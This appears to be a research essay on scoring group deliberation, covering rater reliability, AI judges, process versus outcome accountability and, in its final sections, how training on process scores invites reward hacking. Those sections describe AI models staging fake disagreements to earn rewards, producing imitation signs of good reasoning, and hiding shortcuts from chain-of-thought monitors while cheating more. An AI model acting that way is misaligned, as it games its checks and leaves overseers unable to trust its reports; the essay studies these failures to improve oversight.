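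ODNI grades a sample of each agency's reports. Its Rating Scale is not public, but van Gelder describes it as a 26-page guide with four grades for most standards, from Poor (0) to Excellent (3). Two raters agree on the grades and write comments, and a third checks their work.

According to Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, reports have steadily improved on this scale. Some critics still see the scale as an outdated product of treating analysis like production-line work, but many of them accept that the standards have raised the minimum quality. The improvement is hard to interpret because analysts may also have learned what raters look for.

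If the T2 group wrote up its choice as a report, raters could mark the report down for not analysing the alternative. The directive also requires analysts to use all relevant information, but a rater can't check this from the report alone.

### How many raters an overseer needs

In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) ran what they believe was the first test of whether people apply the standards consistently. Without training, 41 postgraduate students rated 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students per report. The reliability of the three students' combined score (an intraclass correlation) was only 0.29. It was 0.61 for another 36 students, who first practised in small groups by agreeing on grades for a sample report.

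This is weaker evidence for training than it looks, because the 95% intervals mostly overlap (−0.33 to 0.65 without training, −0.10 to 0.89 with it). Marcoci and colleagues had also chosen the reports on which the untrained students agreed least, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat even without training. Both reliability figures come from adding up the grades with equal weights. When Marcoci and colleagues gave more weight to evidence and reasoning than to communication, reliability was 0 without training and 0.49 with it. An overseer should therefore measure reliability using the same rule it plans to use for combining grades.

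In 2019, researchers from the same project, SWARM, published a larger study. Fifteen people who had experience of marking essays trained together for two hours. Each then graded the same 64 reports over four days, using eight of the nine standards. A single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.37, which the researchers class as poor. Averaging several raters helped a great deal, roughly as the *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

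R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For example, if r is 0.3, three raters give a reliability of 0.9/1.6 = 0.56, and it takes ten to reach 0.8. The table compares the study's results with the formula.

| Raters averaged | Reliability in the study | Formula, starting from 0.366 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The researchers count values of 0.60 or higher as good and values above 0.75 as excellent, and they advise using at least three raters. Meier and colleagues' raters agreed at only 0.42 on information pooling, so by the same formula an overseer would need four raters to get above 0.7 on it.

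Removing a bad criterion can improve agreement with less work than adding raters. Without the standard on visual information, three raters reached 0.76, almost the same as six raters using the full set of standards.

These raters were not intelligence professionals, and the invented problems contained everything needed to solve them. Real reports are harder to judge, though professionals may also be better at judging them. Van Gelder says outsiders don't know how reliable the scale is in real use. Unlike these raters, ODNI's two raters discuss their grades instead of scoring independently. One may defer to the other, and then the second opinion adds little.

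### What the Rating Scale may be missing

Ratings of this kind can reveal large differences. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) reports a SWARM study of professional analysts who wrote reports together on an online platform. On average, these reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher for quality of reasoning (Cohen's d) than those the analysts produced with their usual tools. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a typical report from the platform would beat about 91% of the usual ones. The platform combined crowdsourcing with a structured method of comparing analyses, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. It also measures how well raters thought the analysts reasoned, not how often their conclusions were right.

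Van Gelder, who worked on SWARM, doubts that the Rating Scale measures reasoning as well as it should. Several of his criticisms would apply to a rubric for deliberation too:

- **Box-ticking:** A tired rater may reward a report for having a section on assumptions without asking whether it found the important ones. Raters in the 2019 study complained that the scale encouraged this.
- **Unclear boundaries:** A single standard covers sources, data and methods, although a report can describe its sources well and its methods badly. Conversely, a good argument for one explanation has to compare it with others, so the standards on logic and alternatives overlap.
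- **No rule for totals:** Simply adding the grades would make charts as important as logic. Multiplying them would give a report zero for having no charts.
- **Too much work:** To check whether an analyst considered the right alternatives, a rater may have to think through the whole problem again.

To remedy this, he proposed that raters search for flaws. His group developed this into the Reasoning Stress Test, and Hunt Lab's *AAR training course* describes a programme based on it for managers in Australian intelligence. Looking for flaws could be quicker, and it gives writers a list of things to fix. But *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence* acknowledges that raters then ignore any virtues the reasoning has beyond the absence of flaws. The method would also miss what is wrong with T2 unless the list of flaws included "nobody asked what the others knew".

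### Why agreement is not validity

Reliable scores can still be wrong, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters. Raters may share a *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality raises their scores for others. Suppose three raters like how courteous the T2 agents are and each give them 0.9 on every criterion. Their scores agree perfectly but are too high for use of facts, the most important criterion.

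AI judges share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. That sounds small, but k judges whose errors have correlation c provide only about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent judges. For ten judges this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more judges barely helps, since the total can never exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another when the evidence didn't justify it.

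*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) examines what AI judges may be agreeing about. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored responses from 32 models to 100 writing tasks. This was repeated at 11 settings for randomness, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Their scores for individual responses correlated at only 0.72, or 0.67 on a stricter measure that also falls when one judge scores more generously than another. Agreement was lowest on some of the best responses (0.38 on the stricter measure for the top model), probably because good responses differ less from each other, which lowers any correlation. Whatever the reason, an overseer could trust such judges to rank groups across a hundred transcripts but not to score a single transcript, especially when the groups are all fairly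 good.

One response was a pitch to investors for a Chinese company selling private tutoring to schoolchildren. The judges all gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its professional tone and confident projections. None mentioned that China had banned this business in 2021. Song and colleagues then had each judge write down background on the subject and draw up its own rubric before scoring. Claude's score fell from 9.3 to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's fell to 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

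When judges followed this procedure on responses from two of the models, their agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for one and from 0.67 to 0.53 for the other. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement was about surface features such as formatting and fluency. The pitch is a convincing example, but the fall in agreement doesn't prove their conclusion, because judges with different rubrics would disagree more even if their earlier scores had been sound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human ratings to show which scores were better.

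In a further test, the judges' scores correlated at about 0.24 when they wrote their own rubrics independently. Giving them the same five headings, such as "Structure" and "Creativity", raised the correlation to about 0.62, although each judge still decided what the headings meant. Shared headings may lead judges to attend to the same things, even if those are the wrong things to judge.

Comparing AI judges with human raters is a better test than comparing the judges with each other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters. On answer quality, the judges agreed with the raters 88% as well as the raters agreed among themselves. On two more subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%. Criteria such as respect or openness to objections are probably closer to the subjective kind, so an overseer has more reason to check an AI judge on those.

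### Checking the raters

An overseer can take several precautions before its scores have consequences. The simplest is to hide the outcome from the raters and have them score separately, so that hindsight and colleagues' opinions don't affect their scores.

Worked examples help raters use the scale the same way. Bishop notes that ODNI publishes exemplary reports each year and explains why they received their grades. For deliberation, a bad example may be even more useful. If raters see before they start that T2 scored 1.0 for conduct and 0.4 for facts, they learn that courtesy does not raise scores on the other criteria.

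The overseer should also keep some transcripts whose correct scores it already knows, such as invented hidden profiles with a record of each agent's facts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share, and choosing the voting method on that set before applying it to new cases. Percentage agreement is a poor measure of reliability because raters can often agree by chance. If two raters each call 90% of transcripts good at random, they will agree 82% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore recommends measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's κ.

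An overseer can also test for outcome bias by having different raters score T1 and T4, which differ only in their endings. If scores for the same transcript have a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 63 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.05. That many ratings is a lot to ask of people but easy to get from an AI judge, although repeated runs of one judge only measure that judge's bias. A rater who gives every transcript 0.8 would pass this test, so the overseer should also check that T2 scores lower than T1.

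## Whether good process predicts good results

An overseer's process scores can show which groups will decide well only if they have *predictive validity*, which means that groups with higher scores tend to get better results. Agreement between raters doesn't establish this. Meier and colleagues found no link between process scores and results among their 40 pairs, while the robotics teams showed a moderate one. Other researchers have looked for a link in presidential decisions, workplace teams and a forecasting tournament.

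### Presidents in crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, studied how US presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War. They checked each case for seven symptoms of defective decision making, such as considering too few alternatives, searching poorly for information and making no plans in case the chosen option failed. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected US vital interests and the level of international conflict. Crises in which the decision making showed many symptoms tended to turn out worse in both respects.

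An overseer could find several of these symptoms in T2, where nobody looked for information beyond the four shared facts or asked what was wrong with B. But with only 19 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant.

The researchers also had no full transcripts and relied on what others had written about each crisis. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, reexamined the best documented of the 19 cases, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. New evidence suggested that Herek and colleagues' sources for the case were incomplete. Welch questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for a good process. If the sources were inadequate for the best documented crisis, they were probably no better for the others.

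Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, using outcome ratings from 21 foreign policy experts. The group's structure and the way it processed information were both related to how well the decision served national interests and to the level of conflict afterwards. They also tested whether severe crises could explain this link by both disrupting the discussion and leading to bad outcomes, and found that stress and time pressure mattered very little.

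Both studies had outside experts rate the outcomes, so one person's opinion of a president could not determine both scores. Hindsight could still affect the process scores, because Schafer and Crichlow coded the process themselves from case studies, and anyone who reads about a famous crisis knows how it ended. Outcome bias may lead a coder to see more symptoms in a discussion that ended in disaster.

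Hiding the outcome from the coder would not solve this, because the historians knew it too. A historian explaining a disaster searches the records for ignored warnings, but has less reason to look for them after a success. The file on the disaster will then contain more evidence of bad process, even if the two discussions were equally poor.

A small bias of this kind can produce a convincing correlation. Suppose process and outcome are unrelated, but coders raise their process score by half a standard deviation for every standard deviation of improvement in the outcome. The two scores will then correlate at

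0.5 / √(1 + 0.5²) = 0.45

That is almost statistically significant with 19 crises. Nobody knows how large the bias was in either study, so the studies support a link between process and results but don't show how strong it is.

### Which behaviours go with good performance

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies covering 4,795 ordinary teams. Teams that shared more information performed better, with an average correlation of 0.42 after correction for unreliable measurement. The correlation varied widely, with an estimated range of 0.14 to 0.70 in most settings.

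Discussing facts that only one member had known correlated more strongly with performance (0.50) than talking openly about the task in general (0.32). This supports counting the unshared facts a group discusses, as Winquist and Larson's results also suggested. The link was strongest, at 0.53, on hidden profiles with a demonstrably correct answer. It was about 0.36 on other kinds of task, so pooling facts seems to help outside the laboratory puzzles too, although only a few studies covered each of these other kinds.

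Groups shared more information when their members were similar and when more members could have found the right answer alone, even though they needed it less in those cases. An overseer should therefore check most carefully for missing facts in groups of specialists from different fields.

How researchers measured performance also made a large difference:

| Measure of performance | Studies | Correlation with information sharing |
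|---|---|---|
| Someone's evaluation of the team | 4 | 0.51 |
| Quality of the decision, such as its match with an expert's solution | 31 | 0.45 |
| Objective results, such as profit or a simulation score | 8 | 0.21 |

Hindsight could produce this pattern, since people who think a team did well may also remember it as open. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch acknowledge that hindsight may have inflated the results for openness, which researchers often measured by asking members afterwards. But profits depend on many things that a team can't control, which would lower the last figure even if nobody's memory was biased. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also could not correct that figure for errors in measuring performance.

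*Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?* (Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, 2018) combined 150 studies of 9,702 teams. The quality of communication predicted performance better than its frequency did. The best predictor was *information elaboration*, how thoroughly members explain and use the information they share. The worst were counts of messages and reports of how often members met or talked, so an overseer should not reward a transcript for its length. The finding about elaboration needs some caution because, in one typical measure, members report whether they "tried to use all available information". They may be more likely to say yes if they already know their team succeeded.

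Communication researchers have asked more specifically what a group should do during a discussion. Randy Hirokawa's theory lists five functions: analysing the problem, setting goals, identifying alternatives, evaluating the advantages of each, and evaluating the disadvantages of each. The T2 group skipped the last of these. According to A First Look, a companion site to a communication textbook, research suggests that evaluating disadvantages is by far the most important function for a good decision, and that the order in which a group covers the functions matters much less.

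### What happens when people answer for their process

All these findings could also arise because able groups both discuss well and decide well. Experiments can separate the two explanations by holding some people accountable for how they reach a judgement (process accountability) and others for how accurate it is (outcome accountability).

Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability, with some qualifications. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates reported in 1996 that it led people to use more of the information they had, which helped only if the information was relevant. de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that it improved judgements on simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately, but not on *configural* tasks, where the meaning of one fact depends on another. For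 example, high power use matters little in a pump that runs on cheap mains electricity but can make a pump unusable if it runs on a small solar panel. A later study reported the result stated in its title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, point out that most earlier experiments lasted a single session and used tasks that involved little luck. They ran a ten-month experiment in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Starting in August 2014, 1,850 people gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams. The researchers randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, process, or both equally.

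Everyone first took a 90-minute course on ten guidelines, known by the acronym CHAMPS KNOW:

- **Comparison classes:** find out how often similar events have happened.
- **Hunt for information:** learn where to look for it.
- **Adjust:** update forecasts as news arrives and time passes.
- **Models:** look for mathematical and statistical models of past patterns.
- **Post-mortems:** review past mistakes and successes.
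- **Select effort:** work hardest on the questions where it will pay off.
- **Know the power players:** consider their goals and limits.
- **Norms and protocols:** learn the rules that institutions follow.
- **Other perspectives:** look beyond leaders, for example to popular movements.
- **Wildcards:** remember that some uncertainty will remain.

Forecasters judged on process received a score out of 100. Half of it came from four counts that had predicted accuracy in the previous three years: forecasts per question, links in the written explanations, clicks on news stories, and explanations submitted for rating. The forecasters were not told which counts mattered, so the score was harder to game. For the other half, about 11 trained forecasters from another part of the tournament read each explanation without seeing the author's probability. They rated how useful it was and how well it applied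 the guidelines.

This is one of the closest real examples of what an overseer might do. The criteria came partly from past outcomes, which is the recommended answer to the circularity worry, and the scores for new forecasts did not depend on whether those forecasts came true.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities given and what happened. Someone who gives 75% to the outcome that occurs and 25% to the alternative scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. The table shows the accuracy of each group's averaged forecasts. To make the scores easier to compare, the third column gives the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer on every two-option question to get the same score.

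| Judged on | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right answer | Readings that led the reader to update a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |
| Neither | 0.411 | 55% | – |

Judging people on accuracy made their forecasts more accurate than judging them on process did (Cohen's d = 0.23). Individual forecasters in the two groups did about equally well on questions early in the season, but those judged on accuracy did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that guidelines protect people from common errors but discourage them from experimenting, while people judged only on results keep looking for whatever works.

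The last row is much weaker evidence. Chang and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the group judged on neither process nor accuracy. Its members joined through media coverage, used a separate platform and received no training. The gap between them and a comparison group judged on accuracy (d = 0.49) may therefore partly reflect who joined.

Process accountability had its own advantage, which was more persuasive explanations. Forecasters outside the experiment who read an explanation were 29% more likely to change their own forecast if its writer was judged on process rather than accuracy. Chang and colleagues found that 85% of the changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same for both groups of writers. Out of 1,000 readings, process accountability would therefore produce about 90 improved forecasts and outcome accountability about 70.

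In the study's *Appendix*, the researchers attribute the higher usefulness ratings of these explanations largely to their length and to the number of guidelines their writers reported using. An overseer who rewarded process in the same way might mostly get longer explanations, though in this case the extra length seems to have been of some use to readers.

For a deliberation like T1, helping the other members may matter more than it did in the tournament. People judged on both process and accuracy came close to the best group on each measure, and their individual accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people judged on accuracy alone. An overseer who eventually learns the results has good reason to judge people on both, but can't do so when results take decades.

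### Whether the process score was a fair test

A different process score might have done better. Chang and colleagues concede that they tested only one version of each kind of accountability. Half of their process score counted activity, such as clicks on news stories, which is at best a sign of careful thought. Forecasters judged on process also got their scores once a month, while those judged on accuracy got a score whenever a question closed, about three times a month. For the first three months, the forecasters judged on process saw examples of good explanations instead of ratings of their own explanations.

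A more serious problem is that the published sample of the feedback letter for process forecasters includes the line "you will be judged on the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)", followed by an explanation of how the researchers will score their process. This may be a copying error. If the actual letters contained the line, some forecasters could have been unsure whether they were accountable for process or outcome, and the experiment would understate the difference between the two kinds of accountability.

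How much the guidelines helped that year is also in some doubt. Among people judged on accuracy, the averaged forecasts of those without training were just as good (0.269) as those of people with training (0.277). Averaging cancels out many individual errors, though, so it could hide a benefit to individuals. Chang and colleagues defend the guidelines by noting that training in them had improved accuracy in earlier seasons.

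Individual forecasters who reported using more of the guidelines were more accurate, and this held equally in all three groups. Yet the group whose scores depended on using the guidelines was the least accurate. A criterion can therefore predict good results without being a good thing to reward. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe one way this can happen. People who answer for their process may spend their effort on convincing superiors that they are rigorous, and the procedures can become ritual. They also warn about rewarding results instead. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, shifted the timing of shipments so that profits would rise.

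The tournament also directly tested whether the quality of forecasters' explanations predicts their accuracy. Forecasters whose explanations were rated more useful had better Brier scores, with a correlation of magnitude 0.27. The raters were using the explanations to update their own forecasts on open questions, so their ratings were free of the hindsight that weakens the crisis studies. But the correlation compares people across many questions, so it doesn't show that an individual forecast is more likely to be right if its explanation is highly rated.

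### Why a real link can look weak

A correlation of 0.27 may hide a much stronger link, because unreliable ratings shrink correlations, as they may have done with Meier and colleagues' diagnoses. With a true correlation of 0.5, and reliabilities of 0.5 for the process ratings and 0.6 for the decision ratings, the same formula gives

0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.27

Luck of the kind in T3 and T4 lowers the expected correlation further if researchers look at what followed from the decision instead of rating the decision itself. If luck accounts for half of the variation in results, the expected correlation is also multiplied by √0.5, which lowers it to 0.19. A study needs more groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a weaker correlation.

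| Conditions | Expected correlation | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurement and no luck | 0.50 | About 30 |
| Unreliable ratings of process and decision | 0.27 | About 100 |
| The same, with luck causing half of the variation in results | 0.19 | About 210 |

By this standard, most studies of real decisions are far too small. A study of 19 or 31 crises could reliably detect a link between process and results only if the link were very strong or hindsight had exaggerated it.

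Even with perfect ratings, luck can make a valuable process look unimportant. Suppose half of all groups pool their facts and succeed 70% of the time, while the rest don't and succeed 40% of the time. The correlation between pooling and success is only 0.30, so pooling accounts for about 9% of the variance in results, even though most overseers would want to raise the success rate from 40% to 70%.

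Researchers can also use low reliability to excuse a weak correlation. If they assume that both measures have a reliability of 0.1, correcting for unreliability turns an observed correlation of 0.05 into an estimated true correlation of 0.5. They therefore need to measure the reliabilities rather than guess them afterwards. In Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's analysis, the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.37 to 0.42.

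### What a convincing study would need

To avoid hindsight bias, a convincing study would fix its criteria and weights first, then have raters score each transcript before anyone knew the result. Other people, who had not read the transcript, would then judge the result. They would need to decide beforehand what counts as success. Tetlock and Mellers ask, for example, whether an analyst in 1988 was wrong to predict that the Soviet Union would survive five more years but collapse within ten, given that it collapsed after three. They also note that a sound warning can look mistaken if people act on it and prevent the harm.

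A study testing whether good process predicts good results would need several raters per transcript and a couple of hundred groups, or fewer groups that each made many decisions. Averaging a group's results over ten decisions removes most of the effect of luck, if the group works in much the same way each time. The groups should also face problems of similar difficulty, since easy problems tend to produce both calm discussions and good results.

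To find out whether good process causes good results, the researchers would have to randomly assign groups to different processes. They could tell half of the groups to list what each member knows before anyone states a preference, then check whether those groups get higher process scores and make better decisions than the rest. They should also compare the process score with predictors that are easier to measure, such as the length of the transcript or the members' votes before the discussion. If those predict the result equally well, the overseer doesn't need the rubric.

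No study described here meets all these conditions. With AI agents, an overseer could run several hundred hidden-profile tasks, record what each agent knew and assign the discussion procedure at random. That would show whether the overseer's scores predict good decisions on problems with a known answer. A hospital board's decisions would need a separate study, and the researchers would first have to get people to agree on which of those decisions were good.

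## What happens when process scores are used in training

A criterion that predicts good results, as use of the guidelines did in the forecasting tournament, may stop predicting them once an overseer rewards it. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without improving what the overseer wanted to measure. In a deliberation, participants usually do this by producing the signs of good reasoning without reasoning well.

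### How groups learn to imitate good deliberation

Suppose 30 of 100 untrained groups raise an objection before deciding, and 27 of those objections express a real doubt. An objection is then a good sign of real doubt, so the overseer starts giving a bonus to every transcript that contains one. Writing an objection is easier than finding a real fault, so after some training all 100 groups raise one. If the agents are no better at finding faults than before, only 27 of the 100 objections are genuine.

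The T2 agents could earn this bonus without sharing any new facts. For example, one agent could ask whether B might be too heavy, another could reply that B is the lighter pump, and the first could thank it and withdraw the objection. The transcript would then contain an objection, a relevant answer, courtesy and a withdrawal, but still only four of the ten facts.

Each kind of criterion has its own cheap imitation, and an overseer can check for most of them.

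| What the overseer rewards | Cheapest imitation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | Many safe, true statements that don't matter | Delete a step and see whether the conclusion still follows |
| Answered objections | Weak objections that are easy to answer | Have an outside critic write the strongest objection, then look for an answer to it |
| Dissent | An objector who never held the view | Compare with a private judgement from before the discussion |
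| Respect | Stock phrases such as "that's a fair point" | Remove the phrases and see whether the reply still addresses the point |
| Shared facts | Listing every fact, then ignoring them, or inventing some | Compare with the record of what each agent knew, then change a decisive fact and rerun the discussion |
| Coherence between reasons and preferences | Survey answers adjusted to fit the preferred option | Ask about the considerations in a separate session that doesn't mention the options |
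| Influence on other members | Startling or confusing remarks | Remove the remark and see whether decisions get worse on tasks with known answers |

Most of these checks take more work than reading the transcript, so an overseer might run them on a random sample. Checks that require rerunning a discussion work only with AI agents.

### A training run that collapsed

Zhang and colleagues used a process reward model to score each turn, aiming to stop one agent in a pair from contributing nothing. Training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking but don't show how the agents exploited the scorer. Training on final answers alone also collapsed, after about 150 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model on different data and after 20 steps with a smaller model. The collapse alone therefore doesn't show that the process scores caused it.

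If Zhang and colleagues' code matches their published formula, training might have collapsed without any reward hacking. This kind of training divides the current model's probability of writing a turn by its previous version's probability. The resulting ratio starts near 1. Once it passes a cap, often 1.2, success no longer reinforces the turn, although failure can still discourage it. Zhang and colleagues add the process score to this ratio, not to the reward. A turn with a score of 0.9 therefore starts at about 1.9, already over the cap, so the model could learn from that turn only when the pair failed.

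Their remedy still bases the main reward on the final answer and adds two smaller rewards, each with a tenth of its weight. One rewards an agent for influencing the next message. The other applies when the reasoning agent discards its earlier work and starts again. The researchers hide the discarded work and check whether the final answer becomes more likely. If it does, the reward for restarting is +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. They also stop dividing the training signal by the number of turns.

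Training then stayed stable. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the pairs averaged 62.5% across seven mathematics tests, compared with 57.2% for pairs trained the old way and 58.1% for a single agent. Zhang and colleagues also removed one part of the remedy at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version and reported results on four of the tests. The full remedy averaged 50.0%, compared with 47.2% without restarts, 45.0% with the old division and 43.6% without the reward for influence. Each part seems to help, though on one test the gap between 20% and 16.7% is one problem out of 30.

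### JudgePanel's four rewards

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, reward several features of a discussion at once. They trained one model to write an entire panel discussion about which of two answers to a question is better. It writes the opinions of three speakers, a discussion if they disagree, and a verdict. The model first learned to imitate about 8,500 discussions between larger models, all of which had reached the right verdict. It then trained on four rewards:

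- **Locating errors:** A right verdict earns 1. A wrong one earns 0.7 if most speakers were right just before it, 0.5 if most were right at the start, 0.3 if at least one was right at the start, and otherwise 0.
- **Discussion quality:** The reward depends mainly on whether anyone changes their vote.
- **Efficiency:** A right verdict earns 1 if everyone agreed at once, 0.8 if discussion corrected a mistake, and 0.3 otherwise. A wrong verdict earns −0.3 if discussion overturned a correct majority, and otherwise 0.
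- **Format:** The model earns credit for including the required sections and filling in every speaker's evaluation.

In their appendix, Qian and colleagues write that the discussion reward "ensures genuine deliberation independent of outcome". An overseer can test this by keeping the discussion the same and changing only whether the verdict is right.

| Discussion | Reward if the verdict is right | Reward if it is wrong |
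|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees from the start and skips the discussion | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| At least one speaker changes their vote | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| They discuss, but nobody changes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| They disagree but skip the discussion | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The scoring program can't read the discussion | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first two rows show that the reward depends on the outcome. In the four transcripts, all the agents in T1, T3 and T4 switch from B to A, and nobody in T2 changes. If an overseer applied the reward to these transcripts and treated the option that succeeded as the right one, T1 and T3 would earn 1.0, while T2 and T4 would earn 0.3. These scores lead to the same verdicts as judging by outcome, including the two that an overseer judging process should reverse.

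The rewards also give the model a reason to stage disagreements, which is easy because it writes all three speakers. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the model has a 70% chance of choosing the right one. It can have everyone agree at once, or have some speakers start on the other side and then give in. The expected rewards are:

| What the model writes | Locating errors | Discussion | Efficiency |
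|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree at once | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One speaker starts on the other side | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Two speakers start on the other side | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

Staging increases the first two rewards because, if the verdict turns out to be wrong, at least one speaker was still right at some point. It lowers the efficiency reward, so the net effect depends on the weights. Training starts with a weight of 5 on locating errors and 2 on discussion. If efficiency also gets 2, the totals are 6.30, 5.95 and 6.77, with the highest coming from the plan in which two speakers pretend to be wrong. These totals are only a rough guide, because the method rescales each reward before adding them and adjusts the weights during training.

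Nobody knows whether the model learned to choose its verdict first and write the disagreement to fit. Qian and colleagues report that when a speaker changed their vote, the verdict was right 91.0% of the time on one test and 85.7% on another. They take this as evidence of genuine deliberation because they would expect 50% if the changes were random. A better comparison is the model's accuracy on all questions, which was 91.3% and 87.5%. Panels in which someone changed their vote did no better than average, which is also what one would expect if the model chose its verdict first.

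An example in their appendix, from the larger models' discussions, shows how little the reward depends on why a speaker changes position. The panel compares two short programs. One speaker prefers the first program, then switches after another speaker warns that it mishandles negative numbers. The program does check for negative numbers, as the speaker who gave the warning admits. The verdict is still right, because the first program lacks a different check. This is a T3 case, since the group reaches the right answer partly through a false argument, and the discussion would earn full marks for quality.

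Removing the discussion reward lowered the model's accuracy by about three points on both tests, so the reward seems to help the model reach correct verdicts. That is a good reason to use it in a system that only has to produce verdicts, but an overseer who wants to know whether a group reasoned well needs a different measure.

### Rewarding a list of expected steps

An overseer could instead write down what a good discussion should contain and reward a group for covering it. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Barrios and Jin (2026) did something similar with single models that answer questions about images. Each question came with a list of reference steps, much like a rubric with one line per expected point. A matching score from 0 to 1 measured how many of the model's steps were on the list and how much of the list the model covered.

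At first they simply added the matching score to rewards for the right answer and the right format. The model ignored it. Its matching score was 0.480 before training and 0.426 afterwards, about the same as when they left the matching reward out (0.429). They then made credit for the steps depend on the answer:

- Right answer: 0.65 + 0.35 × matching score
- Wrong answer: 0.3 × 0.35 × matching score

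With this reward, the matching score rose to 0.633. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 41.4%, and to 47.5% when training started with answers alone and then gradually introduced harder questions.

Causal Process Reward is mostly outcome supervision, despite its name. A lucky guess with no matching steps receives 0.65, while perfect reasoning that leads to a wrong answer receives 0.105. If an overseer scored groups this way, treating what happened after the decision as the outcome, T3 would score at least six times as high as T4.

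The model may also have learned to imitate the list's wording. The training reward compared wording, while the published scores come from a program that compares meaning. A person checked 53 pairs of steps that this program had counted as matches and rejected 16, although the sample deliberately included many borderline cases. The share of matched steps in the right order also fell from 0.72 to 0.63, though long chains are harder to keep in order. An overseer who uses a rubric in training should have people who haven't seen the scores compare transcripts from before and after training.

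### When the transcript stops showing the real reasons

*Faithfulness* is how accurately written reasoning reflects what produced the decision. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports tests of this. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), the researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned using the hint about one time in four.

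Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to an overseer. In OpenAI's 2025 research, which Naru News and *CoT Monitoring* both describe, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. But when researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it cheated less often and stopped mentioning cheating in its reasoning, so the remaining cheating was harder to find.

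Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of putting direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning. The results come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scorer couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

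If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even as shortcuts became more common.

Reasoning can become unfaithful even if nobody scores it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. These models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

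T3 is the most worrying case for an overseer who scores transcripts. If the overseer marks the group down for following a hunch, the agents can stop relying on hunches, or they can keep doing so and write down some facts in favour of A. The second option is probably easier to learn, and it makes T3 look like T1. The overseer would then lose the only evidence that the group decided badly.

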